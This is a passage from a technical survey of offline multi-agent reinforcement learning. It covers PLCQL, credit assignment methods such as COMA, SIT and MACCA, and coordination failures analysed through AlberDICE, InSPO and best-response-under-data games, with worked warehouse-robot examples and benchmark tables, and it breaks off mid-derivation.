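The 2026 follow-up, *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*, replaces SPaCQL's fixed weighting rule with a small network. The method, PLCQL, uses the next state to choose a single $k$, which sets how many agents' actions to replace. It learns only this number and still draws the agents at random. If two of five robots stand in the narrow aisle, $k=2$ changes the action of at least one of them 70% of the time, even when the other three robots' actions would be safer to change.

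PLCQL treats the choice as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which each choice earns an immediate reward and has no effect on later states. The reward for choosing $k$ is

$$\big(\sigma(-u_k T) + 0.5\big)\,Q_1(s',\mathbf{a}'^{(k)}),$$

where $Q_1$ is one of the ten critics, $T$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which falls from 0.5 towards 0 as disagreement grows. The network learns through proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that limits how much a policy changes in one update.

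This selector maximises a learned value, so it can also be over-optimised. The factor in front of $Q_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so even extreme disagreement can at most halve the reward. In the three-robot example, with $T=1$ and $Q_1$ equal to the mean of the ten critics, the rewards are 18.3 for one replaced robot, 18.1 for two and 17.6 for three. If the value for three were 36 instead of 34, the selector would replace all of them, even though the disagreement is eight times as large as for one. When $Q_1$ is negative, strong disagreement raises the reward instead of lowering it, for example from −20 to about −10.

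In exchange, PLCQL computes its target from one joint action per record instead of $n$, which would be six on a StarCraft map with six agents. It still uses ten critics, and the selector must also be trained. The paper reports faster training but gives no timing figures.

PLCQL usually scores higher than SPaCQL, but most of the gains are small compared with the spread between runs. In the published tables, PLCQL has the higher mean on 26 of 32 datasets, ties on two and loses on four, although the paper's text gives the number of wins as 27. The one-standard-deviation ranges don't overlap for only two of the 26, medium-replay data from cooperative navigation (71.9 for SPaCQL, 95.4 for PLCQL) and expert data from World (112.3 and 133.0). On random data from World, PLCQL scores 84.9, below SPaCQL (94.3) and ICQL-QS (89.9).

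Results on StarCraft vary widely. With medium data from 3s_vs_5z, PLCQL won 37% of its battles with a standard deviation of 41 points, and SPaCQL won 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points. On the same data, CFCQL won 28% with a standard deviation of 3 points.

In an ablation on medium-replay data from cooperative navigation, the full method scores 95.4, compared with 90.6 without the uncertainty factor, 58.2 with $k$ fixed at 1 and 52.2 with $k$ fixed at $n$. The gap of more than 35 points between the full method and the fixed-$k$ variants may not come entirely from choosing $k$ adaptively. The 58.2 matches the published score of ICQL-QS, and 52.2 ± 9.6 matches the published result of CFCQL, which doesn't use the full method's ten critics. If these two rows repeat the older results, the gap includes whatever the ten critics contribute, and the ablation doesn't show how much comes from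 learning $k$.

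## Crediting individual agents when the recorded team is uneven

Learned values can be wrong even for actions in the log, if skilled and unskilled agents acted together and only the team's reward was recorded. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two workers, one more skilled than the other, who each operate a robotic arm to lift a large round object. The reward is the object's height. A method that stays close to these data teaches one arm to copy the less skilled worker.

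Standard datasets hardly cover uneven teams, because their quality grades apply to whole teams. The medium-expert data in *STAIRS-Former* (2026), for example, pool the games of an expert team with those of a weaker team. *MisoDICE* (2025) reports that no public multi-agent datasets of imperfect demonstrations exist. Its own mixture of 200 expert and 1,000 poor trajectories also combines whole teams.

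### How a teammate's mistake changes an action's value

Suppose two warehouse robots each carry one load per step. Robot 1's load is worth 3 and robot 2's is worth 7, but a robot that makes a mistake delivers nothing. A skilled and an unskilled operator swap robots between shifts, so most records pair a correct action with a mistake:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team reward | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
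| Correct | Mistake | 3 | 45 |
| Mistake | Correct | 7 | 45 |
| Correct | Correct | 10 | 5 |
| Mistake | Mistake | 0 | 5 |

The average team reward is 3.7 when robot 1 acts correctly and 6.3 when it makes a mistake. A critic that takes only robot 1's action as input will therefore score the mistake higher, although acting correctly always adds 3 to the team reward. Each average is accurate and based on 50 records, so a penalty on unseen actions would not correct the ranking.

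In *Learning to Coordinate from Offline Datasets with Uncoordinated Behavior Policies*, Ma and Wu (2023) show a similar failure on a 4-by-6 grid. One agent controls a robot's horizontal movement and the other controls its vertical movement. On the top row, the first agent should move forward towards the goal. If the second agent also moves forward, the robot falls off the edge and the team loses 10 points, which lowers the estimated value of the first agent's correct move. Ma and Wu trained each agent separately with BCQ or ICQ on 100 trajectories of random behaviour, and neither method learned an effective policy.

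### Difference rewards and COMA

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. Value decomposition does this implicitly when it fits one value per agent to the team's total. *Difference rewards*, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001, do it explicitly. They compare the team reward with the reward the team would have received if one agent had done something else:

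$$D^i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(c^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big)$$

Here $c^i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as standing still, and the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ stay the same. If standing still delivers nothing, robot 1 gets $3-0=3$ in the first row of the table and $7-7=0$ in the second. Its correct action now earns more than its mistake, whatever robot 2 does. Any action that raises $D^i$ also raises the team reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action.

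The subtracted reward never occurred, so computing it usually takes a simulator, and it is often unclear which action should be the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both difficulties with a method called COMA. It trains a central critic and uses it to compute an *advantage* for each agent, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average action:

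$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{u}\pi^i(u|o^i)\,Q\big(s,(u,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big)$$

The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. It runs over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by its current policy, and keeps the teammates' actions fixed. Suppose the critic has learned the four rewards in the table, later steps don't matter, and both robots currently act correctly half of the time. In the first row, robot 1's advantage is

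$$3 - (0.5\times 3 + 0.5\times 0) = 1.5.$$

In the second row, where robot 1 makes a mistake, its advantage is $7-(0.5\times 10+0.5\times 7) = -1.5$. A baseline shared by the whole team would be 5, the average over all four combinations. With that baseline, robot 1 would get an advantage of −2 for acting correctly in the first row and +2 for its mistake in the second.

Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline does not change the expected direction of the policy update. The update multiplies the baseline by the gradient of $\log\pi^i$, which averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore only reduces noise from teammates' behaviour. On four small StarCraft battles, COMA won between 4 and 10 percentage points more often than a version that differed only in using the shared baseline.

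### Counterfactual credit offline

COMA relies on learning online, where new experience corrects a critic that overrates an action. The proof that its baseline contributes zero on average to the policy gradient also requires actions drawn from the current policy. Logged actions come from the behaviour policy instead, so the average contribution is generally not zero. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023) conclude in *MACCA* that, for this reason, COMA cannot be applied directly to offline data.

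The critic can also misjudge joint actions that are missing from the data. If the ten rarer records are removed from the table, exactly one robot makes a mistake in every remaining record. Robot 1's advantage in the first row still depends on the value of both robots making a mistake, but no record shows this. Robot 1's mistakes now always occur with a reward of 7, so a network that generalises from them might give the unseen joint action a value of 7 as well. Robot 1's advantage for acting correctly would then be $3-(0.5\times 3+0.5\times 7)=-2$, and training would discourage the correct action.

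Shao and colleagues also vary one agent's action at a time in CFCQL, but they use the result for a penalty, not to divide credit. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the counterfactual baseline to groups of agents. Offline, the critic would then have to evaluate joint actions even further from the recorded ones. Some teams of language models can avoid estimation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) computes their credit by re-running the exchange from the point of a decision, but resetting a physical environment to an earlier moment is impractical or impossible.

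Ma and Wu adapt difference rewards to offline data. They train a central critic $Q$ with a version of BCQ that has one action generator per agent. Agent $i$'s contribution is then

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[Q\big(\mathbf{o},(a^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i}_m)\big) - Q\big(\mathbf{o},(c^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i}_m)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ contains all agents' observations and each $\mathbf{a}^{-i}_m$ is a sampled set of teammates' actions. The teammates follow the learned joint policy, except that a randomly chosen group of them takes the default action. Ma and Wu call this *subteam masking*. Each agent then learns to predict $\Delta_i$ from its own observation and action, and this prediction guides its choice among the generated actions.

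With masking, an agent's credit doesn't depend on a single set of teammates, who may be badly coordinated. But masking requires estimating values for unusual situations, such as one robot leg moving while the other stays still. Ma and Wu therefore train two critics and give more weight to the lower value. Without this safeguard, performance dropped sharply, especially on Walker, a two-legged robot. Extrapolation error is evidently still a serious problem even when the generators limit the candidate actions.

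For their uneven datasets, Ma and Wu had each agent follow either a medium or an expert policy. With two agents, each of the four policy combinations supplied a quarter of the trajectories. The table shows average returns over three runs. One of the baselines, central BCQ, controls all joints together. MABCQ is a multi-agent version of BCQ that gives more weight to transitions with high values.

| Data | Robot | Central BCQ | MABCQ | ICQ | Ma and Wu |
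|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | HalfCheetah | 2,465 | 2,614 | 1,649 | 2,937 |
| | Hopper | 408 | 1,364 | 923 | 3,078 |
| | Walker | 591 | 987 | 253 | 1,590 |
| Expert | HalfCheetah | 10,849 | 10,562 | 8,480 | 11,580 |
| | Hopper | 3,624 | 2,544 | 2,870 | 2,428 |
| | Walker | 3,299 | 2,922 | 911 | 3,903 |

The method leads on all three uneven datasets, by a wide margin on Hopper. It also leads on Hopper when all the agents' actions came from a single medium policy, with a return of 2,310, while no baseline exceeded 1,027. On expert data from Hopper, however, it finishes behind all three baselines shown. The uneven datasets are relatively favourable to the method because they contain every pairing of medium and expert agents. The critic would have less to compare if the skilled agent always had a weak partner in the data.

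*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea more cautiously to teams of robots whose networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. The method takes the robots in order and credits each with the change in estimated value once its action is known. In the first row of the warehouse table, the estimate starts at 5, rises to 6.5 with robot 1's correct action and falls to 3 with robot 2's mistake, so their credits are $+1.5$ and $-3.5$. Each robot then imitates only the recorded actions for which its own credit is positive. Errors in the critic can still make a robot imitate the wrong recorded actions, but they cannot lead it to an action it never took in the data.

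### Learning a reward for each agent

Tian and colleagues split the reward itself. A network $f$ estimates a reward for each agent from that agent's observation and action, and training fits the weighted sum of these rewards to the recorded team reward:

$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i}\lambda_i(s,o^i,a^i)\,f(o^i,a^i)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are positive, add up to 1 and come from a second part of the network, which compares each agent's behaviour with the overall state. Five such networks train in parallel. The average of their outputs gives the agent's reward, and records on which the networks disagree count for less later.

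The method, which Tian and colleagues call *Shared Individual Trajectories* (SIT), uses a reward for each agent to split every team trajectory into individual ones and rank them by return. Agents of the same type share these trajectories, so a unit that behaved randomly in the log can learn from a skilled one. SIT samples high-return trajectories more often during training and then uses weighted imitation, much as ICQ does.

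They built 22 uneven datasets of 10,000 trajectories each by combining agents from random, medium and expert teams. SIT had the highest average return on all 22, over five runs. The table shows a selection, with StarCraft returns on a scale from 0 to 20:

| Task | Agents in the data | Data average | ICQ | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 2 random, 1 expert | 7.0 | 13.5 | 17.8 |
| 8m | 1 random, 7 expert | 9.8 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
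| 10m_vs_11m | 1 random, 9 expert | 9.2 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 random, 1 expert | 41.7 | 50.4 | 164.1 |

Several checks suggest that credit assignment is responsible for much of the gain. On 2s3z data where every agent had the same skill level, SIT and ICQ performed about equally. Randomly swapping trajectories between agents did not help ICQ on 3s_vs_5z, so sharing trajectories without assigning credit is not enough. On uneven 2s3z data, the learned rewards also ranked the expert units above the random units of the same type.

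However, the sampling rule depends heavily on these rewards. SIT rescales its trajectory scores to a range from 0 to 20 and samples in proportion to $\exp(\text{score}/0.2)$, so a trajectory with a score of 20 is about 148 times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 19. If the network credits an agent with its teammates' success, training will repeatedly sample that agent's trajectories.

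### Causal masks

Wang and colleagues restrict which parts of the state and joint action can affect each agent's reward. Their method, multi-agent causal credit assignment (MACCA), assumes

$$r^i = f\big(m^i_s\odot s,\; m^i_a\odot\mathbf{a},\; i\big) + \text{noise}, \qquad r = \sum_i r^i.$$

The masks $m^i_s$ and $m^i_a$ contain 1 for each variable that influences agent $i$'s reward and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. During training, the method predicts new masks at each step and minimises the squared error in the team reward plus a penalty on the size of the masks. It also sets small mask entries to zero. Each agent then trains on its estimated reward with an existing offline method, such as per-agent CQL or OMAR.

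The particle environments provide a reward for each agent. To test credit assignment directly, Wang and colleagues hid these rewards and stored only their sum. On expert data from cooperative navigation, OMAR scored 114.9 with individual rewards and 43.7 with only the sum. Adding MACCA raised the sum-only score to 111.7, recovering about 95% of the loss. On random data from the same task, the gain was smaller, from 22.9 to 32.8.

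In StarCraft, the gains were largest on expert data. The win rates below are averages over three runs:

| Map | Data | CQL per agent | CQL with MACCA | OMAR | OMAR with MACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | Expert | 2% | 63% | 44% | 73% |
| | Medium | 1% | 19% | 14% | 20% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Expert | 0% | 59% | 18% | 75% |
| | Medium | 1% | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| MMM2 | Expert | 8% | 60% | 10% | 69% |
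| | Medium | 2% | 25% | 12% | 50% |

MACCA's baselines don't include behaviour cloning, which won 82% of games on 5m_vs_6m and 60% on 6h_vs_8z with Shao and colleagues' expert data. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that part of MACCA's gain only raises weak methods to the level of behaviour cloning. The experiments show that hiding individual rewards lowers performance and that MACCA can recover much of the loss. But they use the usual dataset grades, in which teammates have similar skill, so they don't test an expert paired with a beginner.

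### Whether team rewards determine the split

A learned split of the team reward among agents is also a learned objective, and many splits can fit the same team rewards. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that individual rewards can always be summed into a team reward but cannot be recovered from that sum. *COSAC* (2026) likewise calls credit assignment from a shared reward underdetermined.

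If the warehouse log has only the 90 records in which one robot acts correctly and the other makes a mistake, it establishes just two sums, 3 and 7. Any split fits these sums if acting correctly adds 4 more for robot 2 than for robot 1. The true effects, 3 for robot 1 and 7 for robot 2, meet this condition, but so do −2 and 2, which would teach robot 1 to make mistakes. More records of the same two kinds would not help. Adding the ten rarer records would identify the true effects, because the log would then show each robot both acting correctly and making a mistake while its partner's behaviour stays the same.

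Wang and colleagues answer this objection with a proof that the team reward identifies both the masks and the individual rewards, a claim they keep in the journal version, *MACCA* (2025). In the proof, they write the individual rewards as a weighted sum of known functions and find the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty guarantees a single solution for any dataset, but that solution may not be the true one. On the 90 records, with one weight for each robot's action and a very small penalty, ridge regression fits every team reward almost perfectly but ranks robot 1's actions in the wrong order, with a reward of 1.5 for acting correctly and 3.5 for a mistake.

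The proof also assumes a causal graph with no link between the robots' actions. This log violates that assumption, because one robot always acts correctly when the other doesn't. The claim may hold for logs in which agents vary their actions independently, but someone who has only a log cannot collect the combinations of actions missing from it.

MACCA's sparse masks are a more practical solution because they rule out splits in which every agent's reward depends on everything. On expert data from 5m_vs_6m, OMAR won 44% of its battles without a split, 38% with a split that used full masks and 73% with the complete method. A split can therefore make results worse if nothing constrains it. The amount of sparsity also has to be tuned. In cooperative navigation, the final score was 69 with no penalty on the state masks, 112 with a penalty weight of 0.007 and 76 with a weight of 0.05. Choosing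 the weight by these scores requires a simulator.

Tian and colleagues use disagreement between their five networks to detect unreliable rewards. This works if the networks learn different splits, but networks with the same design can also learn the same wrong one. The design affects which split they learn. When Tian and colleagues replaced their weighted sum with a monotonic network like QMIX's and trained it on the same 2s3z data, it ranked the agents incorrectly and led to poor policies. They could recognise the error because they had built the dataset and knew which agents were random.

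Even when the team reward is split correctly among agents, each agent's share can be the wrong objective for it to optimise. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that credit assignment must preserve the environment's optimal policy, and that making the shares add up to the team reward guarantees this only under certain conditions. According to *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is because one agent's action can change its teammates' future rewards. Foerster and colleagues had already noted that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team.

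Suppose robot 1 can either drive into a narrow aisle and deliver its load, worth 3, or wait so that robot 2 can deliver a load worth 7. A difference reward is higher for waiting, as is COMA's advantage with an accurate critic, because both are calculated from the team's total reward. A split that correctly credits each delivery to the robot that made it gives robot 1 3 for driving in and 0 for waiting. If robot 1 maximises its own share, it drives in and the team earns 3 instead of 7.

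## Two small games where agents fail without any value error

In every failure so far, a learned estimate was wrong, such as the critic's value for an unseen joint action or one agent's share of the team reward. But a team can fail even when it has the exact reward of every joint action. This can happen when the agents turn a good joint plan into separate policies, or when each agent adapts to recorded teammates whose behaviour has since changed.

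### Two solutions in the same data

*AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-step game that works like the narrow aisle. Two agents each choose A or B, and they earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Suppose half the records in the data are AB and half are BA, where the first letter is agent 1's choice, so that every record is an optimal solution.

Each agent chose A in half of the records, so behaviour cloning gives each agent a policy that picks A half of the time. When the agents act separately, all four pairs come up equally often. The team chooses a bad pair half of the time and earns 0.5 on average, although it earned 1 in every record.

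More data or a better network would not help, because this is the best solution to the problem that cloning sets. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose A, cloning maximises

$$\tfrac12\ln\big[p(1-q)\big] + \tfrac12\ln\big[(1-p)\,q\big],$$

which is highest at $p=q=\tfrac12$. A team that always played AB would earn 1, but it would give the recorded pair BA a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Cloning therefore has to cover both solutions when the team needs to choose one. Larger teams do worse. If five robots must all keep left or all keep right, and the data contain both conventions equally often, separate copies agree only once in 16 times.

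Weighting the records by their value doesn't solve this, because AB and BA are equally good. Suppose a third of the records are AA, so that the records earn 0.67 on average. Plain cloning then earns 0.44. Weighted imitation with exact values can eliminate the influence of AA, but the team then returns to the 50/50 policies and earns 0.5, which is still below the records' average.

A better model of the joint behaviour doesn't help if separate policies replace it afterwards. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) demonstrates this with continuous actions, where the two best joint actions are $(-1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1)$. A generative model of the whole team reproduced both solutions, but the separate policies trained from it behaved almost independently, and most of their actions fell near the middle of the range, away from both solutions.

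The problem disappears if agents choose in order and each sees the earlier choices. *Oryx* works this way. In one test maze, two agents must first pick different colours and later get past each other at a junction. Oryx succeeded in 99% of attempts after training on mixed data and 94% after training on expert data. Without access to earlier agents' actions, it never succeeded. Independent colour choices would differ about half the time, so the missing information must also have hurt the agents later in the maze. But agents that must act only on their own observations can't use this remedy.

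### Correcting the state distribution

Bui, Nguyen and Mai (2024), in *ComaDICE*, address a different part of distribution shift. Their method penalises a team for reaching unfamiliar states as well as for taking unfamiliar actions. It uses the *stationary distribution* $\rho^{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf a)$, which describes how often a team visits each state and takes each joint action there, with later visits discounted. ComaDICE maximises

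$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf a)\sim\rho^{\boldsymbol\pi}}\big[r(s,\mathbf a)\big] - \alpha\,D_f\big(\rho^{\boldsymbol\pi}\,\|\,\rho^{\boldsymbol\beta}\big),$$

where $D_f$ measures the difference between the new team's distribution and that of the data.

The solution gives each record a weight $w(s,\mathbf a)$, which is how often the best team would produce it divided by how often it appears in the data. Each agent then imitates its own recorded actions with these weights. Bui and colleagues prove that no other set of separate policies does better on the weighted imitation problem. But in the game above, AB and BA get equal weights, and the best imitation is the 50/50 policy. Matsunaga and colleagues show the same failure for a multi-agent version of OptiDICE, an earlier method that also ends in separate weighted cloning.

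ComaDICE nevertheless has or ties for the highest average win rate on 14 of 15 tasks in a newer version of the StarCraft challenge with random starting positions and unit types. It also leads on 10 of 12 simulated robot datasets. On expert data from Hopper, its return was 2,828, compared with 860 for OMIGA. These results don't show that separate imitation is safe when the data mix several solutions. The StarCraft data came from trained teams, which may mostly have settled on one way of playing.

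### AlberDICE: one agent at a time against current teammates

AlberDICE also works with stationary distributions, but its agents take turns. On agent $i$'s turn, the teammates' *current* policies stay fixed and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,\mathbf a)\sim\rho^{(\pi^i,\boldsymbol\pi^{-i})}}\big[r(s,\mathbf a)\big] - \alpha\,KL\big(\rho^{(\pi^i,\boldsymbol\pi^{-i})}\,\|\,\rho^{D}\big),$$

where $\rho^D$ is the distribution of the recorded states and joint actions. Suppose agent 2 currently chooses B 60% of the time. For agent 1, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. The penalty also favours A, which leads to an unrecorded pair 40% of the time, compared with 60% for B. Agent 1 therefore moves towards A. On agent 2's turn, B has become the better choice by a wider margin, and the team settles on AB.

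Like MACQL's penalty, this one covers the whole joint action, but it grows more slowly. If the agents choose independently in a given state, both in the data and under their new policies, their Kullback–Leibler divergences add up. In the earlier example of five agents who each go from choosing 50/50 between two actions to always choosing the same one, the total is $5\ln 2\approx 3.5$, whereas MACQL's measure is 31.

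To estimate the objective from a log, AlberDICE resamples the records in proportion to

$$\frac{\prod_{j\ne i}\pi^j(a^j|s)}{\boldsymbol\beta^{-i}(\mathbf a^{-i}|s,a^i)}.$$

This favours records in which the teammates acted as they would now. The denominator comes from a network that learns the recorded behaviour before main training begins. Resampling keeps very large weights from making training unstable, but it cannot supply suitable records if the log has none.

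All agents maximise the same objective, so no turn can lower it. For finite problems with exact solutions, Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the process converges to a *Nash policy* of the penalised problem, where no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. A Nash policy is not necessarily the best team policy. Without the penalty, even the 50/50 pair is a Nash policy, because A and B both earn 0.5 against a teammate that chooses at random. Alternating updates move away from this pair once either agent leans towards one action.

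Matsunaga and colleagues then made the game harsher by setting the reward for BB to −2. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization*, tested more methods on it, including their own, InSPO. The table gives average rewards over five runs, with the listed pairs equally common in each dataset:

| Data | Cloning | OMAR | CFCQL | OMIGA | AlberDICE | InSPO |
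|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BA | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AA, AB, BA | 0.23 | −2.00 | −0.38 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.73 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OMAR's −2 follows from accurate averages. In the data without BB, an agent that chose B always earned 1, and one that chose A earned 0.5 on average, so both agents choose B and earn −2. When the data contain all four pairs, A averages 0.5 and B averages −0.5, so both choose A and earn 0. CFCQL's failures are less clear evidence. For discrete actions it uses QMIX, which cannot represent this reward table, so its poor scores may be partly due to value errors.

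*Bridge* extends the game over several steps. Two agents start side by side on a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one must step back. The best dataset combines perfect runs, some with agent 1 going first and others with agent 2 going first, and has an average score of −1.26. Cloning scored −2.21 and AlberDICE −1.27. After Matsunaga and colleagues added an equal number of random runs, AlberDICE still scored −1.29, while cloning fell to −5.88.

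In a larger simulated warehouse, AlberDICE's advantage depended on the layout. With six robots on a map with many narrow passages, AlberDICE scored 9.65 and the next best method, cloning, scored 8.90. On a smaller map with wider passages, OMAR did slightly better than AlberDICE with four and six robots.

Matsunaga and colleagues also measured how often each method chose unfamiliar joint actions in StarCraft. They trained a network to recognise recorded pairs of state and joint action, and set its threshold so that 0.1% of the recorded pairs counted as unfamiliar.

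| Method | 8m_vs_9m: unfamiliar | 8m_vs_9m: wins | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: unfamiliar | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.1% | 48% | 0.3% | 45% |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 12% | 26.2% | 31% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% | 5.7% | 60% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% | 1.6% | 63% |

AlberDICE chose far fewer unfamiliar joint actions than ICQ or OMAR. But on 8m_vs_9m, cloning each agent separately produced such actions no more often than the data did, so this map hardly tests the problem of two solutions. AlberDICE's lead over cloning must come from something else, probably its preference for better recorded actions.

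### InSPO and rare solutions

Liu and colleagues criticise AlberDICE because, when it extracts a policy, it evaluates actions that the policy generates, which may not be in the data. They also argue that it can settle too early on a mediocre solution that dominates the data.

Their own method, *In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (InSPO), updates the agents in a random order and trains them only on recorded actions. Let $\bar Q^i(s,a^i)$ be the average value of agent $i$'s action when the agents already updated in this round follow their new policies and the rest follow their old ones. The agent's new policy is then

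$$\pi^i(a^i|s)\;\propto\;\beta^i(a^i|s)^{\frac{\eta}{\eta+h}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar Q^i(s,a^i)}{\eta+h}\right).$$

As in ICQ, $\eta$ controls how closely the policy follows the data. The new parameter, $h$, weights a bonus for *entropy*, the spread of a policy over different actions. With $h=0$, the formula has the same form as ICQ's. With $h=\eta$, it takes the square root of each action's recorded share, so a share of 1% counts as 10% before the formula accounts for the actions' values. An action that the agent never took stays at zero.

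The order of updates matters in the harsher game, where the data contain AA, AB and BA. If the agents update in turn, agent 1 switches to B because its teammate usually chooses A. Agent 2 then responds to this change by staying with A, which gives BA. When Liu and colleagues updated both agents at once, the learned probabilities were 0.44 for AA, 0.23 and 0.21 for the two good pairs, and 0.12 for BB. Cloning each agent separately gives almost the same probabilities.

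Taking turns is not enough when the data favour a poor solution. In another game, two agents choose among A, B and C. They earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C, and lose 20 if their choices differ. In the data, each agent chose A 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With such a teammate, A earns 0 on average and C earns −16. C earns more than A only if the teammate chooses C more than five eighths as often as A, but in the data the teammate chose C one eighth as often.

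AlberDICE, OMAR, CFCQL and OMIGA settled on AA and earned 5. InSPO found CC and earned 20, but without the entropy bonus it also settled on AA. When the data contained all choices equally often, every method except cloning found CC.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, InSPO never lowers its objective and converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*, which here means a Nash policy of a problem whose rewards include the data penalty and the entropy bonus. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the team will find the best such policy, and too small a bonus would leave it at AA. The derivation also assumes that the recorded agents acted independently. The dataset of AB and BA violates this assumption, but InSPO still solved that case.

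On Bridge, InSPO scored −1.26 and −1.27 on the two datasets. Its average win rate over 16 StarCraft datasets was 55%, compared with 54% for CFCQL and 38% for cloning. InSPO did better than CFCQL on mixed data from 3s_vs_5z (78% to 60%) and worse on medium data from 2s3z (23% to 40%). Liu and colleagues note that StarCraft has few competing solutions, which may explain why InSPO's average is so close to CFCQL's.

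### Best responses to recorded teammates

AlberDICE and InSPO take account of what teammates do now. Many actor-critic methods instead update each agent against what its teammates did in the log. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, call this *best response under data* (BRUD). With a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ and parameters $\theta_i$, the update follows

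$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J = \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf o,\mathbf a)\sim D}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o^i)\;\nabla_{u}Q(\mathbf o,u,\mathbf a^{-i})\big|_{u=\mu_i(o^i)}\Big].$$

Agent $i$'s own action $u$ comes from its current policy, and $\mathbf a^{-i}$ comes from the recorded data. To isolate the effect of this choice, Tilbury and colleagues study single-step games with no states and two agents, $x$ and $y$. Each agent's policy is a single number, $\theta_x$ or $\theta_y$, which is also its action. They assume that the reward function is known exactly, so there is no critic that could be wrong.

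In the *sign-agreement game*, the reward is $R=a_xa_y$, so the agents should both choose large positive numbers or both choose large negative ones. The derivative of the reward with respect to $a_x$ is $a_y$. Averaged over the recorded actions of agent $y$, this gives the mean $\bar a_y$. The two gradients are therefore

$$\nabla R = (\theta_y,\theta_x), \qquad \nabla J_{\text{BRUD}} = (\bar a_y,\bar a_x).$$

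The true gradient depends on the agents' current policies, but the BRUD gradient doesn't, so it points in the same direction throughout training.

Tilbury and colleagues drew actions uniformly between −1 and 1, and the sample means were $(\bar a_x,\bar a_y)=(-0.02,\,0.04)$. Every update then raises $a_x$ and lowers $a_y$, wherever training starts. If actions must stay between −1 and 1, the team ends at $(1,-1)$ with a reward of −1, the lowest possible.

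If training starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with a step size of 1, the reward rises from 0.25 to 0.28 after six steps, then falls, reaching −1 after 75 steps. Each agent's own objective, its average reward against the recorded teammate, keeps rising until its action reaches the limit. Agent $x$'s objective rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and agent $y$'s from −0.01 to 0.02. This is over-optimisation even though the reward is known perfectly, because each agent optimises against its teammate's recorded behaviour, which the teammate no longer follows.

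The data cover the whole range of actions, and more data would not help. The two means differ from zero only because of sampling noise. A larger sample would bring them closer to zero, but they would still have opposite signs about half the time. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, repeated the game with data that covered the full range of actions, and MADDPG again failed to find the optimum. Their remedy, which generates new data to match the current policies, belongs with the learned models discussed later.

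The same update can occur online, where agents learn from a buffer of their recent experience. Tilbury and colleagues found that larger buffers, which hold older actions, led to worse learning paths. The agents still reached a high reward in the end because they kept adding new experience to the buffer.

How much the data must satisfy depends on how strongly the agents' actions interact:

| Reward | True gradient for $x$ | BRUD gradient for $x$ | Requirement on the data |
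|---|---|---|---|
| $a_x+a_y$ | $1$ | $1$ | None |
| $a_xa_y$ | $\theta_y$ | $\bar a_y$ | Means with the same sign |
| $-(a_x-a_y)^2$ | $2(\theta_y-\theta_x)$ | $2(\bar a_y-\theta_x)$ | Equal means |

In the last of these games, the agents should choose the same number, and any number will do. Under BRUD, each agent moves to its teammate's recorded mean. If those means are 0.5 and −0.5, the agents swap positions instead of meeting.

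### Twin Peaks: more varied data, worse result

*Twin Peaks* adds a stronger interaction:

$$R = -A(a_x^2+a_y^2) - B(a_xa_y)^2 + C\,a_xa_y.$$

With $A=1$, $B=4$ and $C=5$, the reward is highest when both actions are 0.61 or both are −0.61. For agent $x$, the BRUD gradient is

$$-2A\theta_x - 2B\theta_x\big(\bar a_y^2+\sigma_y^2\big) + C\bar a_y,$$

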